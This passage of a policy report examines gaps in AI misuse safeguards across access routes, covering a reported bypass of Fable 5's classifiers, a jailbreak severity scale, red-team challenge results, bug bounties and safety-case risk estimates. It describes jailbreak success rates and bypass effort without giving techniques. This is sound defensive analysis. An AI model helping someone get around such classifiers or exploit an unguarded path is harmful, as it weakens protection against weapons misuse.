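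This arrangement should work well against someone using a stolen key, but less well if the customer is misusing the model, because the warning goes to that same customer. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, so for now Anthropic has no stored traffic from them to search for patterns over time.

### Ranking gaps by severity

Three days after the June launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A developer that may need to restrict a path to certain users should therefore set up identity checks in advance.

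The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could do the same. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it argued that the bypass reached only this "safety margin". It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

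Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The severity of the bypass was still in dispute two weeks later, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a US think tank. CNAS urged the government to set up a standing process for assessing jailbreaks and to match its response to the risk.

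Anthropic later published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other three factors.

The same questions can help a developer rank coverage gaps. An unguarded path would probably score high for breadth and ease of use, because plainly worded requests on many topics may succeed. How easily attackers can find it depends partly on who has access. Any customer can try a public batch service, while a staff tool is harder to reach.

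A coverage gap with a low score needs regular review because its severity can change. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that helps a model find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but would score zero today. Conversely, a gap that scored zero may become serious as soon as a developer puts a more capable model on the unguarded path.

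### Guarding likely paths or every path

Anthropic's policy required the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic took this to mean it had to identify the "most salient and high-likelihood paths" by which AI could help people obtain and use such weapons, and put significant obstacles in those paths.

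"Paths" here means ways of causing harm, such as using a publicly known jailbreak to get weeks of guidance, rather than combinations of access route, language and settings. The two are connected because an attacker could get the same guidance through an access route with weaker safeguards. Anthropic considered one such case, where an attacker exploits a trusted user's exemption, and judged it unlikely.

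Anthropic acknowledged that someone could read its policy as requiring it to guard against any path to harm, or to make its safeguards 100% effective. It rejected both readings because the policy didn't explicitly require either. The policy also provided for monitoring and rapid repair, which implied that defences would sometimes fail. Finally, the policy called for proportional measures, and Anthropic thought that guarding against very unlikely paths could use far more resources than the benefit justified and take effort away from other safety work.

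Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly proposes justifying a release by showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low".

The case for uniform coverage is that attackers can choose their path. Someone who fails in the chat app can try the API, then a reseller, and keep using whichever works. A path with little ordinary traffic could therefore attract most of the misuse once attackers find its weakness. A developer may also fail to assess a path at all, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms.

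*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers state, for each major deployment configuration, whether the safeguards are adequate. One verdict per model isn't enough, because companies may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms.

The argument about attackers' choices supports making the most dangerous requests about equally hard to fulfil on every path, with vetting or close monitoring where a guard is off. The safeguards don't have to be identical, since a text-only service needs no image guard and a vetted virologist may need answers that a stranger shouldn't get. For minor harms, the drawbacks of extra safeguards could easily outweigh the benefits.

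### What an unguarded path saves an attacker

Anthropic's red-teaming gives an idea of how much work a guard can add. In a public challenge, people tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an early version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

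A path without classifiers would still have refusal training. But Anthropic noted in the same report that widely known jailbreaks could bypass refusals in most models at the time. Such a path could therefore save a skilled attacker most of the 50 hours, which Anthropic's bug bounty priced at up to $26,000. The average also leaves out the 335 people who got past the first question but never finished, some of whom might have succeeded without the classifiers.

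The guard also seems to have lowered the quality of the answers. Across the eight questions, answers from successful jailbreaks scored about 69% as many points for detail as an unrestricted model's answers. Some of that difference may be because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

In a separate trial, 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience planned how to obtain a virus. The eight who used an unrestricted model did significantly better than the eight who had only internet search. Another eight used a guarded model with an expert's jailbreak and did no better than the internet group. The trial was small and tested only one jailbreak. The unrestricted model also had no safeguards, so an access route that lacked only the classifiers might have helped people less.

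Anthropic's products may be less protected than the system tested in the challenge. The company used smaller classifiers in production and aimed for fewer false alarms, and it warned that both choices might make jailbreaks easier.

Anthropic expected effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. In a footnote, it compared such a jailbreak to an outage of the output classifiers in which harmful queries got answers, calling the outage similar, "although worse". It expected such outages to be rare. By that measure, a platform without guards for eleven months was far outside the plan, even though most attackers could not reach it.

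### Models on other companies' platforms

Anthropic's policy also required it to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner had different safeguards. The company said it had done this internally but kept the details confidential.

A companion document, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the real-time guards as consistent across environments and the access controls as uniform. Offline monitoring and rapid response also covered every environment, but with "some technical implementation differences". Those differences might be trivial, or they might mean staff review a reseller's traffic much later. Neither description gives outsiders test results for each environment.

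Anthropic also promised to inventory its deployed models across product surfaces and to keep testing whether safeguards performed consistently. It promised to take corrective action within 30 days of learning of a change that could seriously weaken its safety argument. These promises come closer to uniform coverage than the standard does.

### The UK's five principles

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends five steps:

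1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards, including limits on access and measures to keep the other safeguards effective.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, and have third parties collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements.

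A developer could apply all five steps to its chat app and still miss a gap in its batch service. To avoid this, Halden can name the paths in its requirements at the first step, then list safeguards and evidence for each path.

### A safety case with one untested path

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that an AI assistant does not raise a certain kind of risk above a set threshold. To support this, the developer measures how long red-teamers need to get around the safeguards and estimates how many real attackers would give up before succeeding.

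The model calculates the expected harm per year as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer subtracts the harm that would happen without the assistant to find how much the assistant adds.

Safeguards reduce the risk by adding time. If an attacker needs r answers and can get Q a day from an unrestricted model, the work takes r/Q days. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, so the chance of success changes as follows:

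p<sub>with safeguards</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>without safeguards</sub>(r/Q)

Suppose Halden has tested H3 in the chat app and the API, but not in the batch service. An attacker needs 200 answers at 10 a day, which takes 20 days, and then has a 5% chance of success. Getting around the tested safeguards adds 100 days. Half of attackers would persist for 20 days, but only 4% would persist for 120. With 20 attempts a year, and leaving aside attacks that would succeed without AI, the expected number of successes is:

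- on the tested paths: 20 × 4% × 5% = 0.04 a year
- on a path with no working safeguards: 20 × 50% × 5% = 0.5 a year

If only one attacker in ten used an unguarded batch service, the total risk would be 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.086 a year, more than twice the risk on the tested paths alone. If Halden's limit were 0.06, it could leave the batch service unguarded only if no more than about 4% of attackers would use it. A risk-based standard can therefore allow an unguarded path in principle, but the developer needs good evidence that attackers won't find it, and such evidence is hard to get.

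The untested path also weakens two claims in the example safety case. One is that the safeguards in the evaluation are a conservative stand-in for those in deployment. The API results don't support this claim for the batch service unless Halden can show that batch requests go through equally strong safeguards.

The other claim is that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support it by pointing to the developer's procedures and judging that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. Neither argument rules out a configuration mistake inside the company, like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

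The case also implies a deadline for finding gaps. In the paper's example simulation, the risk passes the threshold three months after the safeguards fail completely. The developer has one month to correct a problem after identifying it, which leaves about two months to notice it. An hourly test input would catch a missing guard well within that time, but an annual review could easily miss the deadline.

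Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is also poorly suited to harms that need only a few requests or a few days, because the developer might not have time to respond.

Halden could support its safety case by tracing a batch request through the guards and running matched pairs against the API. Until then, it can estimate its total risk as if the batch service had no working safeguards. If that total is too high, Halden has to restrict the service.

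### Bug bounties and public disclosure

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic's 2025 programme offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its real-time defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Such a programme can find weak safeguards on public products, but most participants can't reach a contractor platform or a staff tool. A developer could also pay smaller rewards for showing that any path fails to screen a harmless test input, so participants wouldn't need to obtain dangerous answers.

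Hours spent testing are hard to interpret without knowing who did the work. Fable 5's bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. CNAS reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have broadly welcomed public disclosure programmes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advise developers to define the scope clearly, address known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. For a coverage gap, that means recording the model version, access route and settings as well as the prompt. The agencies also warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

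### Outside evaluators and legal duties

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asks developers for a version as close as possible to the one they will release, with the same tools, settings and safeguards. It also asks for one without safety filters, to learn what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Even with both versions, the results apply only to the configurations tested, and a reseller may configure the model differently.

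Embedded evaluators work inside a company and can have access closer to that of its staff. With enough access, they could inspect routing, exemptions and internal platforms that a bounty hunter can't reach. Anthropic has announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting company. Outsiders need to know which systems the evaluators could inspect and what the evaluators were free to publish in order to judge whether they covered a developer's paths.

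The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet duties under the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should adopt a safety framework, report on each model's risks and safeguards, and report serious incidents. They should also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues note, the code doesn't specify what that means in practice. A developer and an evaluator could therefore disagree about whether access should include batch services, resellers or contractor platforms.

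A company's safety framework can also affect its legal duties. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) studied the frameworks of 12 AI companies and found that new laws increasingly include these frameworks in their reporting requirements. If a framework commits a company to safeguards only on the most likely routes to misuse, a regulator may have trouble using it to require tests of the others. If a developer finds a gap before anyone is harmed, the gap may not count as a serious incident, so other companies might learn about it only if the developer publishes it.
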